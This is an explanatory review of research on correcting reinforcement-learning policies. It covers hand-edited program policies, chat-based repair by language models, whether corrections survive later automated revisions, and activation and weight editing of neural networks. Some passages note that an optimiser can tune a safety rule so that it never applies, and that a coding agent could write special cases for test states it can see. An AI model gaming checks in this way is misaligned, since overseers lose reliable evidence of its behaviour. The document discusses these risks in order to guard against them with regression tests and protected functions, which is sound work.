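The safety override in the MLES CartPole program, which pushes the cart the wrong way when the pole falls to the left, shows what can go wrong. Someone watching the program would probably not notice, because it never dropped the pole in its test runs. Someone who did notice, perhaps by comparing mirror-image states, would find the block quickly because a comment labels it. The obvious edit makes the strong push follow the direction of the lean:

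```
if |theta| > 0.15 and |theta_dot| > 0.4:
    if theta * theta_dot >= 0:
        control = control + 30 * sign(theta)
    else:
        control = control - 30
```

Here `sign(theta)` is 1 when the pole leans right and −1 when it leans left. In the earlier example of a pole falling to the left, the total is now −12.75 − 30 = −42.75, and the cart correctly moves left.

But the second branch has the same problem, and the edit doesn't fix it. Suppose the pole leans 0.16 radians to the left and is swinging back towards upright at 0.5 radians per second. The main formula gives −6.45, the override lowers this to −36.45, and the program pushes left. In the mirror image, the main formula gives 6.45, the override lowers this to −23.55, and the program pushes left again. A consistent policy would push in opposite directions in the two cases. People can't detect the remaining error from the score,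 because the score was already at its maximum before the edit.

### Three people and three Karel programs

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could improve programs they had not written. The paper's system, LEAPS, produces Karel programs without a language model. It trains a neural network to turn lists of numbers into programs, then searches for a list whose program earns a high return. The editing experiment used three tasks on which LEAPS fell short of the maximum return of 1 and, for each task, the program with the median return out of five searches.

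The three participants had programming experience but did not know Karel or the tasks. Each had 30 minutes per program, which included learning the language and working out what the program did. The interface showed the robot running the current version, along with that version's return and the best return so far. One edit meant adding, removing or changing one action or one control statement, such as an "if" or a "repeat". Participants first made up to five edits, then tried again with up to three.

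The last two columns of the table show how much of the gap between the original return and 1 the edits closed.

| Task | Original return | Mean return, 3 edits | Mean return, 5 edits | Gap closed, 3 edits | Gap closed, 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 64% | 100% |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 67% | 89% |
| Harvester (pick up a marker from every cell) | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 72% | 79% |

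Across these results, Trivedi and colleagues report an average improvement of 97.1 per cent with three edits and 125 per cent with five. Both averages depend heavily on FourCorner, which started so low that its gains were 200 and 268 per cent. Without FourCorner, the averages are about 46 and 53 per cent.

The share of the gap closed is a fairer measure, and by it the participants did well on every task. With five edits, all three reached 1.00 on TopOff and 0.89 on Harvester. The best neural policies in the same paper averaged 0.63 on TopOff, 0.36 on FourCorner and 0.90 on Harvester, so the edited programs were far better on TopOff and FourCorner and about equal on Harvester.

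The three-edit results are less impressive than they look, because participants had already worked on the same program with five edits and knew what helped. Even with that practice, one person seems to have failed on FourCorner. If each corner is worth 0.25, the published mean of 0.75 and standard deviation of 0.35 are possible only if two people reached 1.00 and the third stayed at the original 0.25.

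### What the FourCorner repair changed

The original FourCorner program consists almost entirely of right turns:

```
turn right, turn right
move
turn right (more than 20 times)
put down a marker
turn right, turn right
```

Four right turns bring the robot back to the direction it started from, so most of these lines have no effect. The published three-edit repair leaves nearly all of them in place and builds two loops around the last few lines:

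```
repeat 4 times:
    repeat 9 times:
        move
    put down a marker
    turn right
turn right
```

The loops take the robot around the grid and solve most of the task. The earlier lines only determine the robot's position and direction when the loops begin. The participant reused two existing commands but otherwise wrote a new solution. Someone who knew the task and the language could have written nearly the same loops without seeing the original program.

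The repair also depends on the size of the grid. Nine moves take the robot from one corner to the next on the training grid, but on a larger grid the robot would put its markers in the wrong places. A loop that moves the robot while the front is clear would work on a grid of any size. Trivedi and colleagues test LEAPS programs on 100 by 100 grids, but those tests compare training methods and do not include the edited programs.

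The experiment had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much reading the programs helped. Participants saw the return after every change, so they could have tried random edits and kept those that raised it. The experiment could have compared them with a simple search that did the same, and with a second group that wrote programs from scratch in the same 30 minutes. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that people can diagnose and improve the programs in a way that neural policies don't allow, but nobody in the experiment tried to improve a neural policy.

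### Editing a teammate between rounds

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with several comparison groups. Each participant played Overcooked-AI with a policy. The person and the policy each control one cook in a shared kitchen, and they have 200 steps to deliver as many soups as possible.

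The first example shows why a player might want to correct a teammate. In a ring-shaped kitchen, a person tried to pass ingredients across the middle counter to a published neural teammate that was unfamiliar with this strategy. The teammate stood still for about 80 per cent of the remaining game, and the team scored zero. When the person adapted to the teammate's preferred strategy instead, the team scored 40. The player could easily see the fault but had no way to correct it.

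The editable teammates were decision trees. Each test in a tree asks a yes-or-no question about the kitchen, such as what a player is holding. Each leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, gives the probabilities of actions such as fetching an onion. Reinforcement learning produced trees with 256 leaves. Pruning then removed branches that could never apply, which left two leaves in the tree for one kitchen and three in the tree for the other.

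The 50 participants were mostly engineering students. They played four rounds in each of two kitchens, in five groups of ten:

- One group could edit the teammate's tree between rounds.
- One group saw a tree that the computer had retrained for five minutes on their play.
- One group saw a tree that never changed.
- One group played with the same unchanging tree but never saw it.
- One group played with a neural policy that never changed.

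People in the editing group could add, remove or change tests, and they could change the actions or their probabilities. They had no time limit, and their trees could have up to 16 leaves.

In the first kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to hand items to each other. Based on each person's best round, the neural group scored significantly higher than all four tree groups, including the one that could edit. The editing group's scores dropped after the first round and later rose, but did not improve significantly overall. In the third or fourth round, however, several people in this group beat the neural group's best score.

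Editing helped in the second kitchen, where the cooks could work separately or together. The editing group improved significantly over the four rounds, and in the last round it scored significantly higher than the group that saw the fixed tree. Paleja and colleagues also conclude from each person's best round that editable trees did better than fixed ones. The neural group did not do significantly better than the editing group, but with ten people in each group, this is weak evidence that the two were equally good.

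The editing group also started from a weaker policy. With a simulated partner, the tree scored 315 to the neural policy's 403 in the first kitchen, and 171 to 295 in the second. Editing may have helped more in the second kitchen because the tree had more room to improve there. But no group came near the 408 points that two simple hand-written programs earned in that kitchen by sharing ingredients, although those programs played with each other, not with a person.

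When people could see the tree but not edit it, their team did not score measurably higher than when they could not see it. Few studies directly compare reading a policy with changing it, and this result supports the view that readable policies are useful mainly because people can edit them.

In the second kitchen, people familiar with decision trees scored higher in the last round and improved more than others. Paleja and colleagues report an average usability score of 58 for the editing interface, with a standard deviation of 28. Some people rated it above 75 and others below 35.

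As with FourCorner, many of these edits may have been closer to writing a policy than repairing one. A person who expanded a three-leaf tree to 16 leaves would have written most of the final policy.

### Thresholds and structure

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds of edits people find difficult. Participants edited decision trees for a classifier that predicted income, house prices or heart disease. A classifier is easier to correct than a policy. Raising a threshold from 5 to 5.5 changes the path only for cases that fall between those values, so an editor can count how many predictions become right or wrong. In a policy, the same edit also changes which states the agent reaches next, and parts of the program that nobody edited may handle those states.

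Chen and colleagues began with 14 university students, who wrote and edited rules while a display showed how accurate the rules were. The students often asked for help choosing thresholds. One, for example, wanted to know the normal range for resting blood pressure. Others could tell that a rule was incomplete but not which branch to change. Some made many small edits with little success, then threw the rule away and started again.

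They then built CoExplain, an editor that can suggest two kinds of changes. A threshold change adjusts the numbers and leaves the tests and their order alone. To find better numbers, the system converts the person's tree into an equivalent neural network. The test x ≥ τ becomes a unit with the output

σ(x − τ),

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If p and q are the outputs of two tests, a further unit computes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only when both tests are fully true. The system then trains only the thresholds, and the person can lock any that should stay the same.

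A structural change can add, remove or rearrange tests. The system trains the whole network, then fits a new tree to it. To stop the new tree from drifting too far from what the person wrote, training minimises

L = L_data + λ_b · L_behaviour + λ_t · L_topology.

The first term measures errors on the training data. The second measures disagreement with the predictions of the person's tree. The third counts the insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other, and is meant to keep the two similar in structure. The person sets the weights λ_b and λ_t with two sliders.

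In the main study, 43 people used either a read-only tree, a tree they could edit by hand, or CoExplain. Both editing groups understood the model better than the read-only group and brought it closer to the rules they were aiming for. CoExplain users needed fewer edits and less time than those who edited by hand. Chen and colleagues suggest that people learn more from writing rules than from reading them. If this also holds for policies, editing a program could help people predict what the policy will do as well as improve its performance.

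The same division of labour could work for policy programs, with a person writing a new branch and an optimiser setting its constants. This would help because constants in a policy often interact. However, if a new safety rule lowers the return on the training runs, the optimiser can cancel it by setting the threshold so that the rule never applies. Tuning similarly left thresholds with no effect in the ball-in-cup policy.

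### Programs copied from a neural policy

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a trained neural policy and turns it into an editable program. The method, INTERPRETER, works like this:

1. Run a policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Look up which action the neural policy would take in each state.
3. Fit a small decision tree to all the examples collected so far. If the neural policy comes with estimates of how good each action is, give more weight to states where a bad action would cost more.
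4. Run the new tree, collect more examples and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best and convert it into a program.

INTERPRETER also leaves out idle inputs and allows tests on the difference between two inputs. In a tennis game, for example, a test could check whether the ball is higher than the paddle. Such a test is much easier to edit than a weighted sum of every input.

A hand edit changes only the program, not the neural policy it was copied from. If someone later retrains the neural policy and runs INTERPRETER again, the new program will not contain the correction unless someone adds it again. The same problem affects any policy program that an automated search might replace. To keep a correction, the person who makes it also needs to save it as a test that every later version has to pass.

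### What human authors leave undone

Participants in the LEAPS experiment came close to the maximum return within 30 minutes. In *Can You Improve My Code?*, Abdollahi, Ameen and colleagues (2023) gave people similar feedback on harder tasks, and they did much worse. Computing science students were asked to write a program for either Lunar Lander or Highway, a game of driving on a three-lane road. They had up to 60 minutes, during which they could play the game, run their program and watch its readings and score. Higher scores earned them more money.

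Forty people agreed to take part, and 27 submitted a working program of their own. On Lunar Lander, 11 of the 12 participants scored below zero even with their best program. On Highway, 11 of the 15 participants had a best program that crashed in at least 22 of 25 runs.

Abdollahi and colleagues then improved these programs with an automatic search called POLIS. It takes one line at a time, tries short replacements and tunes any numbers in them, then keeps the replacement that gives the best score. It repeats this until changing a single line no longer helps. The median score rose from about −115 to 67 on Lunar Lander and from 12.7 to 35.4 on Highway. Every program improved on average, though two Lunar Lander programs gained less than three points.

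On Highway, POLIS changed an average of two to nine lines per program, and every program then scored above 33. This suggests that people had found a workable structure but filled in many of the conditions and actions badly. Lunar Lander programs often needed larger changes. The best one went from −21.5 to 252.9, but POLIS changed about 30 of its 52 lines.

The comparison somewhat favors POLIS, which used the actions of a trained neural policy to choose which replacements to test in the game. The participants had only their own experience to guide them and were working in an unfamiliar language. Still, the comparison shows that people can miss simple improvements even when they have a readable program and a live score.

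People probably did so much better with the LEAPS programs because the tasks differ. Karel has a few commands with visible effects, and the only numbers in its programs are repeat counts. Lunar Lander and Highway programs have to turn continuous readings into actions, so a small error in a comparison or constant can ruin a run. Most controllers that language models write in Python are more like these programs than Karel's, so the LEAPS results are a poor guide to how easily people could correct those controllers.

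### When a better score is not the intended correction

One Highway program shows how an automatic repair can miss what the author wanted. With plain names in place of the original symbols, its rule for slowing down begins:

```
if nearest_car_lane == own_lane and
        nearest_car_lane - own_lane > 200:
    slow down
```

The condition can never be true, because the difference is zero whenever the two lanes are the same. A second condition, joined by "or", has the same mistake for another car, so the program never slows down. The original code uses `o[5]` and `o[1]` for the lane readings, which makes the mistake harder to see. The author may have meant to subtract the cars' positions along the road.

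POLIS raised this program's score from 6.8 to 39.0. In the new version, the car slows down while changing lanes and never accelerates. Abdollahi and colleagues think the author wanted the car to slow down when another car was in the same lane, but that alone does not make the new version slow down. The program now drives much better, but someone who wanted a car that brakes behind slower traffic would still have to correct it.

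A higher return is therefore not enough to show editability. One way to measure it is to collect a large set of states and mark the subset F in which the person wants a different action. Two numbers then describe the edit:

fixed = (states in F where the new program acts as intended) / (all states in F)

disturbed = (states outside F where the action changed) / (all states outside F).

For the CartPole edit, suppose F contains the states in which the pole leans left and the override applies, and the matching right-leaning states are the standard for what the program should do. If the pole is falling in half of the states in F and swinging back in the other half, and the program takes the wrong action in all of them before the edit, the edit fixes 50 per cent and disturbs none. The average score may well be 500 before and after the edit. The set should include states from runs of both the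 original and the edited program, because the edit can lead the agent to states it never reached before.

Trivedi, Paleja and Abdollahi and their colleagues all judged changes to policies mainly by the score. They told people to raise the score and let them see it, which makes trial and error much easier. But a person with a reliable score can also leave the work to an automatic search, as POLIS did. As a way to correct an agent after seeing it go wrong, hand editing is most valuable when the score does not capture the fault. The person must then judge whether an edit worked from the agent's behaviour and the code, and these experiments did not test how well people can do that.

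None of the policies in these experiments came from a language model, so the results don't show whether the names and comments in generated Python would help people find the right lines or mislead them.

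## Should a person edit the code or ask the language model to change it?

Someone who can't find the right lines in a policy program can describe the fault and let a language model rewrite the code. In the CartPole override, the obvious hand edit left the rest of the program alone but fixed only one of the two faulty branches. A user might instead tell the model, "when the pole falls to the left, the cart pushes the wrong way". The model might then repair both branches, but it might also retune the gains or add another override, and the score could stay at 500 in every case.

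Whether users edit the code themselves or ask the model to change it, they have to notice the fault and check the result. Asking the model saves them from finding the lines and writing the change, but they then have to make sure it changed nothing else.

### Correcting a robot by chat

In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) had 35 people teach tasks to five kinds of robot by typing messages next to a simulation. None of them were engineers or knew robot code. The language model PaLM 2-S answered each message with 10 to 15 lines of code, the simulated robot carried it out, and the person responded to what they saw. The researchers asked them to comment on the robot's behaviour and not on the code. The participants decided whether the robot had succeeded, and a session counted as a failure after seven rounds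 of feedback.

The code in this study listed weighted goals, such as keeping the gripper close to an apple, and a separate planner worked out the movements that best met them, so the code was not a policy program. When asked to lift the apple higher, the model changed a goal and the planner found the new movement. Correcting a policy program is probably harder, because the model has to rewrite the rule that produces the movement.

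Liang and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on 299 successful sessions. One learned to give the final code straight away, and the other learned to predict whole conversations. Before each reply, the second version generates eight possible continuations, including the person's future messages, and picks the one that reaches success in the fewest rounds. It then sends the first piece of code from that continuation.

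The table shows results on 27 tasks that were not in the training data. The last column is the share of sessions that failed at the first instruction but succeeded after corrections.

| Model | Success at first instruction | Success after corrections | Total success | First failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2-S | 17.5% | 21.9% | 39.4% | 27% |
| Trained to give the final code | 41.7% | 17.8% | 59.4% | 31% |
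| Trained on whole conversations | 34.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% | 48% |

The model with the best first attempts was much worse at using corrections than the one trained on whole conversations. So a model that writes good policies from a single prompt may not be a good choice for repairing them.

Most individual corrections failed. After the first reply, people judged that the robot had responded correctly to their latest message 18.1 per cent of the time with the original model and 26.5 per cent with the best one. These figures make a typical session look worse than it was, because failed sessions lasted five or six rounds and successful ones two or three, so failed sessions count for more in the average. The original model succeeded at least once on 22 of the 27 tasks, so most of them were possible. PaLM 2-S dates from 2023, and a newer model would probably do better, though this experiment can't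 show by how much.

The median round of chat took 56 seconds, most of which people spent watching the robot, so a user could try five corrections in about five minutes. The tasks are too different from the Karel editing tasks to compare speeds fairly, but chat users didn't have to learn a programming language.

Giving instructions also takes skill. Liang and colleagues classed 10 of the 35 people as top users, based on their success rate and the difficulty of their tasks. They labelled these people's sessions in the training data, then had the model treat every user as a top user. Removing this step lowered the conversation-trained model's success rate on unseen tasks by 10.5 percentage points on the two robots they tested. Some people evidently teach better than others, and a model can partly make up for the difference.

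### Correcting a driving policy

In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, Zhu (2026) tested instructions on actual policy programs. The task was a version of Car Racing that gives the policy the positions of the track tiles instead of an image. People typed instructions and recorded their own driving with a gamepad. A language model turned the instructions into a Python program with named intermediate results, and an optimiser fitted the program's constants to the recorded driving. People could watch the car, read an English summary of its strategy, and add or remove instructions and recordings.

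The analysis covers 34 people, of whom 29 had little or no experience of developing AI. Half used this system, and the other half could only record their driving to train a neural policy. The study therefore compares two ways of teaching a car and does not test whether instructions work better than hand editing.

The two groups' policies were about equally fast from a normal start on the training track, with average speeds of 51.5 and 49.6. But the instruction group needed 44 per cent less recorded driving, and its policies were faster by 8.1 on unfamiliar tracks, by 8.5 from awkward starting positions and by 11.0 when random noise disturbed the controls. These three differences in speed were statistically significant.

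These gains took only about 55 tokens of text per person, or roughly 40 words. To check whether the instructions mattered, Zhu had the model write a program without them and fitted it to the same recordings. The resulting programs were significantly slower in every condition. The instruction group took 36 minutes on average, and the other group took 28. This difference was not significant, but with 17 people in each group, giving instructions could still take longer.

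People did not seem to know how well their corrections would generalise. The instruction group's programs were clearly faster than the other group's on unfamiliar tracks, but the instruction group did not expect significantly better driving there than the other group did.

### When an instruction is not precise enough

Some participants borrowed terms from the strategy summary to make their instructions more exact. One summary mentioned a variable called `border`, which is 1 at a sharp corner. A participant then asked for maximum speed when `border` was below 0.4. The model's new line is equivalent to:

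```
if border_max < 0.4:
    target_speed = 1
else:
    target_speed = base_target
```

The threshold is what the participant asked for, but the target speed needs checking. The target speeds in the earlier summary were 25 and 85, and on that scale a target of 1 would almost stop the car, but the new program may use a scale on which 1 is the maximum. A person can look for the scale in the code, but someone who only gives instructions has to watch the car to find out.

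The recordings also limit what an instruction can do. If a user asks the car to go fast but records slow driving, the system treats the recorded speed as fast. It can't make the car go faster than it did in the recordings, but a person editing the code could enter a higher speed.

In an early test of the system, the model wrote a steering rule that included the car's turning speed. The weight on this term should have been negative, to damp wobble. But drivers going round a bend steer in the direction the car is already turning, so the optimiser learned a positive weight and the wobble got worse. A programmer who noticed the wrong sign could fix it in seconds. The human teacher has to monitor training closely and work out the root cause of poor driving, as Zhu acknowledges, and this takes much of the skill that instructions are meant to make unnecessary.

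Instructions can also change parts of a program that the user was happy with. Whenever a user adds an instruction in Zhu's system, the model writes the whole structure again from the full list of instructions, without the existing code as input. The optimiser then refits all the constants. A request for slower cornering could therefore also change the steering rule.

Neither study measured such side effects. In the chat study, people rated only whether the robot responded to their latest message, so a reply could get a good rating even if it broke something that had worked before. Counting the states in which the action changed without reason, as suggested for hand edits, would work equally well here.

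### Which route suits which fault

Neither study included a group that edited the code by hand, so there is no direct evidence on which method produces better corrections. Editing by hand is safer when the person knows which line is wrong and how to fix it, as when a steering weight has the wrong sign, because the rest of the code stays the same. Asking the model is more useful when the repair needs new logic in several places, or when the person can't read code.

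A programmer can also combine the two by asking the model for the smallest change that fixes the fault, then reading the changed lines (the diff) before accepting it. This takes less skill than writing the change, but the programmer still has to notice a wrong sign or an unexpected scale.

Anyone who describes a fault to the model also has to decide how much of the run to show it. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) compares two options using Python policies for eight Atari games, with automatic feedback instead of human messages. The model revised the policy after seeing either a single observation, action and reward or a longer stretch of play. The longer record worked better in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, and the single step worked better in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest, so a user may need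 to try both.

### Does a correction last?

A correction, whether made by hand or by asking the language model, can disappear if a model keeps revising the program. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed and colleagues had a model revise an Atari policy after every episode, always starting from the latest version. They report that the revisions did not steadily improve the policy. Across 360 episodes, 72 per cent scored below the best program found so far in the same run, and 28 per cent scored more than a quarter lower than the previous episode.

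The 72 per cent figure sounds worse than it is. Each run had 20 episodes. If the 20 scores were in random order with no ties, an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, would be new bests, and the other 82 per cent would fall below the best so far. The 28 per cent figure better measures losses from one revision to the next, but some of those drops may be bad luck, because each program played only one episode before it was revised. None of the revised programs crashed or returned an invalid action, so checking that the code worked would not have caught the harmful ones.

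*EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 16 control, navigation, driving and robotics tasks. Each agent could edit its policy freely but had only 128 training episodes per task. The researchers scored each submitted version on 16 cases the agent never saw. The totals below combine the published success rates for different kinds of edit and task, but exclude returns to an earlier structure and repeat tests of the same code.

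| Language model in the coding agent | Edits | Edits that set a new best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 117 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 212 | 28% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 196 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 265 | 17% |

More than half of even the best agent's edits failed to set a new best score. Some of these edits may have left the score unchanged or recovered part of an earlier loss, rather than making the policy worse.

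The log of Claude Opus 4.7 on Car Racing shows how a gain can be lost. Early on, the car got stuck on the grass because it braked too much. The agent switched to continuous forward motion, which set a new best. Near the end of the run, after the agent had removed active braking, the car again failed to recover in situations it had previously handled. The agent restored its earlier braking strategy but did not set a new best.

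A search can also overfit its training data. In a trial by Nie and colleagues, a model repeatedly revised a program that trains a classifier, and later revisions fitted the training data better but did worse on held-out data. A policy search that reuses a few training runs could go wrong in the same way, though this was a single trial and the program was not a policy.

None of these three studies tracks a correction made by a person, so we can't tell from their figures how often such a correction would survive later revisions. But even a small risk per revision adds up. If every revision had a 5 per cent chance of undoing a correction, the correction would have about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving 20 revisions.

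Whether a change survives also depends on what the system keeps between revisions. In Zhu's system, a hand edit to the code would be lost as soon as the user added another instruction, but instructions stay on the list until the user removes them. Liang and colleagues warn that early instructions in a long chat can be lost once the chat exceeds the amount of text the model can process. The search in *Code to Control* starts each revision from the current code, which would include any hand edit. But the model would have no explanation for the edit unless the person also recorded the reason.

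Searches usually guard against bad revisions by keeping the best-scoring program, but this can remove a correction. If a user makes a car brake earlier behind slower traffic and this lowers its return, the search will return an older program without the extra braking. If a correction leaves the score unchanged, like the CartPole fix, whether the search keeps it depends on how ties are broken. Wang and colleagues choose the later submission, which would favour the corrected program, but other searches may keep the earlier one.

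### Ways to protect a correction

The most direct protection is a regression test, which checks that every later version still behaves as the person wanted. For the CartPole fix, the mirror-image comparison could be this test if the saved states include both a pole falling to the left and one swinging back from the left.

A search should reject any program that fails the test. If the search only subtracts points for a failure, a higher return elsewhere can outweigh it. Some of the test states should stay hidden from the coding agent, which could otherwise write a special case for each state it can see. EvoPolicyGym separates visible training cases from hidden ones, so a tester could add a person's corrections to the hidden set.

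Another option is to put the correction in a function that the model can't change. In the set-up that Nie and colleagues use, an engineer marks which functions the model may revise. A protected function that runs last can overrule the rest of the policy:

```
def choose_action(state):
    action = evolved_policy(state)   # open to revision
    return corrected(state, action)  # protected
```

For the Highway program that never slowed down, `corrected` could brake whenever a slower car was close ahead in the same lane. This works only if its readings keep the same meaning and units, so it should take them directly from the environment and not from code that the model can rewrite. The search will also adapt to the protected function. It might produce programs that change lanes constantly so that the braking rule rarely applies.

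Dividing a program into open and protected functions may also affect how well the search works. Nie and colleagues gave a model each data-analysis task both as one editable function and as several, with equivalent instructions. On one task, the best result from several functions beat 86.6 per cent of entries in a public competition, against 72.7 per cent for the single function. On another, the single function did better, at 75.6 against 54.6 per cent. With only five runs each, these results don't show which layout is generally better.

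A version history helps when a later revision has undone a person's correction. In EvoPolicyGym, a harmful edit stays in the agent's workspace until the agent repairs it, but the server keeps an unchangeable copy of every submitted version. A person with copies like these can run the regression test on each one to find the revision that undid the correction. Restoring the version before that revision would also discard every later improvement, so it is usually better to put the lost lines back into the current program.

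A person is more likely to notice the loss straight away when diffs are small. The policies that GPT-5.5 wrote for EvoPolicyGym's perception and planning tasks had 68 branches on average, too many to reread after every revision. Ahmed and colleagues found that successful revisions tended to be small and concrete, so asking for small changes need not hold a search back. In their Pong example, the old program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height. The new one aimed for where the ball would be five steps later and cut the permitted error from 8 pixels to 4. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next episode.

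A reviewer could read both Pong changes in a minute but couldn't tell from the score which one helped, because the model made them together. Testing each change separately would answer that, but it would take extra episodes.

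## Can neural agents be corrected in comparable ways?

Nobody in Trivedi and colleagues' editing experiment tried to repair a neural policy. Other researchers have since changed how neural policies behave by altering some of the policies' internal numbers, without retraining them. People can also correct a network with older methods that don't require looking inside it.

### Retraining and named concepts

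The usual remedy is more training. A person can supply corrected examples, each pairing a state with the action the policy should have taken, and gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network gives those actions. Alternatively, the person watches two runs and picks the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each run a number R so that

P(person prefers run A to run B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

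matches the person's choices. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to raise R. If run A scores 2 and run B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73 per cent.

With either method, the person doesn't have to read code or find the cause of the fault. In Zhu's study, for example, one group only had to record its own driving. But retraining can change every weight, so it is hard to predict what else will change. Retraining can also leave the fault in place. *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (Coelho and Solowjow, 2026) tested a robot policy after 30,000 steps of extra training on one task, putting objects into a basket. In 84 of 505 runs, the gripper still closed beside the object and lifted nothing.

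Designers can also build a network with intermediate values that people can correct. In a concept bottleneck, the first part of the network turns the camera image into a few named numbers, such as "car ahead", and the second part chooses an action from those numbers alone. If "car ahead" is 0.1 when a lorry fills the image, a person can set it to 1, and the car should brake. This corrects one decision but not the policy, because the first part will make the same mistake next time. It also doesn't help if the number is right and the second part responds badly to it. The network may also learn to encode extra information in the numbers, such as 0.90 for a car on a bend and 0.95 for a car on a straight, so overwriting them can have side effects.

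Hierarchical policies allow a similar correction. One policy picks a sub-task and another carries it out. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 20 works on such policies, and some of these works label the levels with symbols or words. A person could then, for example, replace "overtake" with "follow" without changing the network that steers.

### Changing a maze agent's activations

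*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes edits to the activations of a 3.5-million-weight network that looks for cheese in a maze. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes for each input, and unlike the weights, they change at every step. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it is somewhere else, the agent sometimes ignores it and heads for the corner.

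The network has 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations about halfway through. The researchers inspected them and found 11 whose high values follow the cheese. They replaced the values in these 11 grids with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The grids therefore seem to represent mainly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

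Next, the researchers picked a target square and set the activation at the matching point of one grid to +5.5. The agent often walked there. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct path. The average over all squares in 13 by 13 mazes was 0.647 with one edited grid and 0.695 with all eleven. These are probabilities per step, not the share of runs in which the agent arrived. An agent with a steady 0.647 chance of making each correct move would complete a ten-step direct path only about 1 per cent of the time, although it could still arrive by a longer route. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

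The agent's original fault, ignoring the cheese, was harder to correct. Mini and colleagues calculated how the agent's activations change when cheese is present. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it, the obvious fix, had no effect.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar experiment with an agent that pushes boxes. The researchers added a vector to the activations for chosen squares to make the agent plan a different route. Edits to the agent's own route worked more often than edits to the boxes' routes, and both worked much more often than edits with random vectors.

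Activation edits leave the stored policy unchanged, so they are easy to undo but have to be applied every time the policy runs.

### Editing weights directly

Editing a neural network's weights changes it permanently. In a blog post of November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues proposed weight-space programming, in which a language model reads a network's weights and writes new ones without training. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a failing neural policy for a simulated car in a single reply by changing 3.5 per cent of the policy's weights. The blog post's examples are relatively simple, and the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*.

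Follow-up studies have tried this on π0.5, a robot policy with more than 3 billion weights that turns camera images and a typed instruction into arm movements. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, found that the policy could turn on a stove but picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". The network stores each word or word fragment as a row of 2,048 numbers. In the best of three sessions, Astra moved 65 of these rows towards the rows of familiar task words:

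new row = (1 − α) · old row + α · target row,

with α between 0.5 and 1. On 765 reworded instructions that Astra had not seen, the number of successes rose from 660 to 704. The edit repaired 48 failures and broke four successes.

The outcome did not change for any of the 430 instructions without an edited fragment. This was predictable because the network never reads the edited rows for those instructions, so it computes exactly the same actions given the same images and random numbers. Similarly, a programmer who edits a branch can be sure that the program will behave the same in any state that never reaches it. There is no such assurance for new sentences that contain an edited fragment.

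In 13 further sessions on other robot faults, Astra withdrew 12 of its edits, and the one it kept brought no significant gain.

### A repair for a misread instruction

In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) worked with a version of π0.5 that had not been trained on their tasks. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the simulated robot usually picked up the cube and dropped it before reaching the bowl. It succeeded in 9 of 64 practice runs.

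To find the cause, they replayed 21 recorded moments when the robot let go too early, changing only the instruction. Renaming the cube made no difference. When they moved "in the bowl" next to the cube, only one to three of the 21 early releases remained. They concluded that the policy applied "in the bowl" only to the banana. With the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", the unedited policy succeeded in 22 of 32 runs, compared with 3 of 32 for the original wording.

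Their edit makes the network process the original instruction as it would the clearer one. They replayed six of the early releases with both wordings and recorded the activations in 17 layers of the part that handles images and language. For each layer, let the rows of K be its inputs under the original wording, and the rows of V the changes in its output that the clearer wording causes. The change to the layer's weights is

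ΔW = Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λI)⁻¹ V,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that limits the size of the change. This is a single calculation, so no training is needed.

The formula is easier to understand with only one recorded input k and one wanted change v. Any input x then receives the extra output

(x · k) / (k · k + λ) · v.

If k is (3, 4) and λ is negligible, an identical input receives all of v, the input (3, 0) receives 36 per cent of it, and (4, −3) receives none. The edit therefore acts most strongly on inputs that resemble the recorded ones. Someone watching the robot can't tell how closely its internal numbers in a new situation resemble the recorded ones.

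The actual edit used 72 inputs per layer. It raised the number of successes on 128 new starts from 27 to 106, fixing 81 failures and causing 2 new ones. The researchers also tested a random change of the same size on 64 of these starts. With that change, the policy succeeded on 9, in line with the 13 and 9 successes of the unedited policy in two attempts. On the same 64 starts, the edited policy succeeded on 50 and the unedited policy succeeded on 57 when given the clearer instruction, so anyone who can change the instruction doesn't need the edit.

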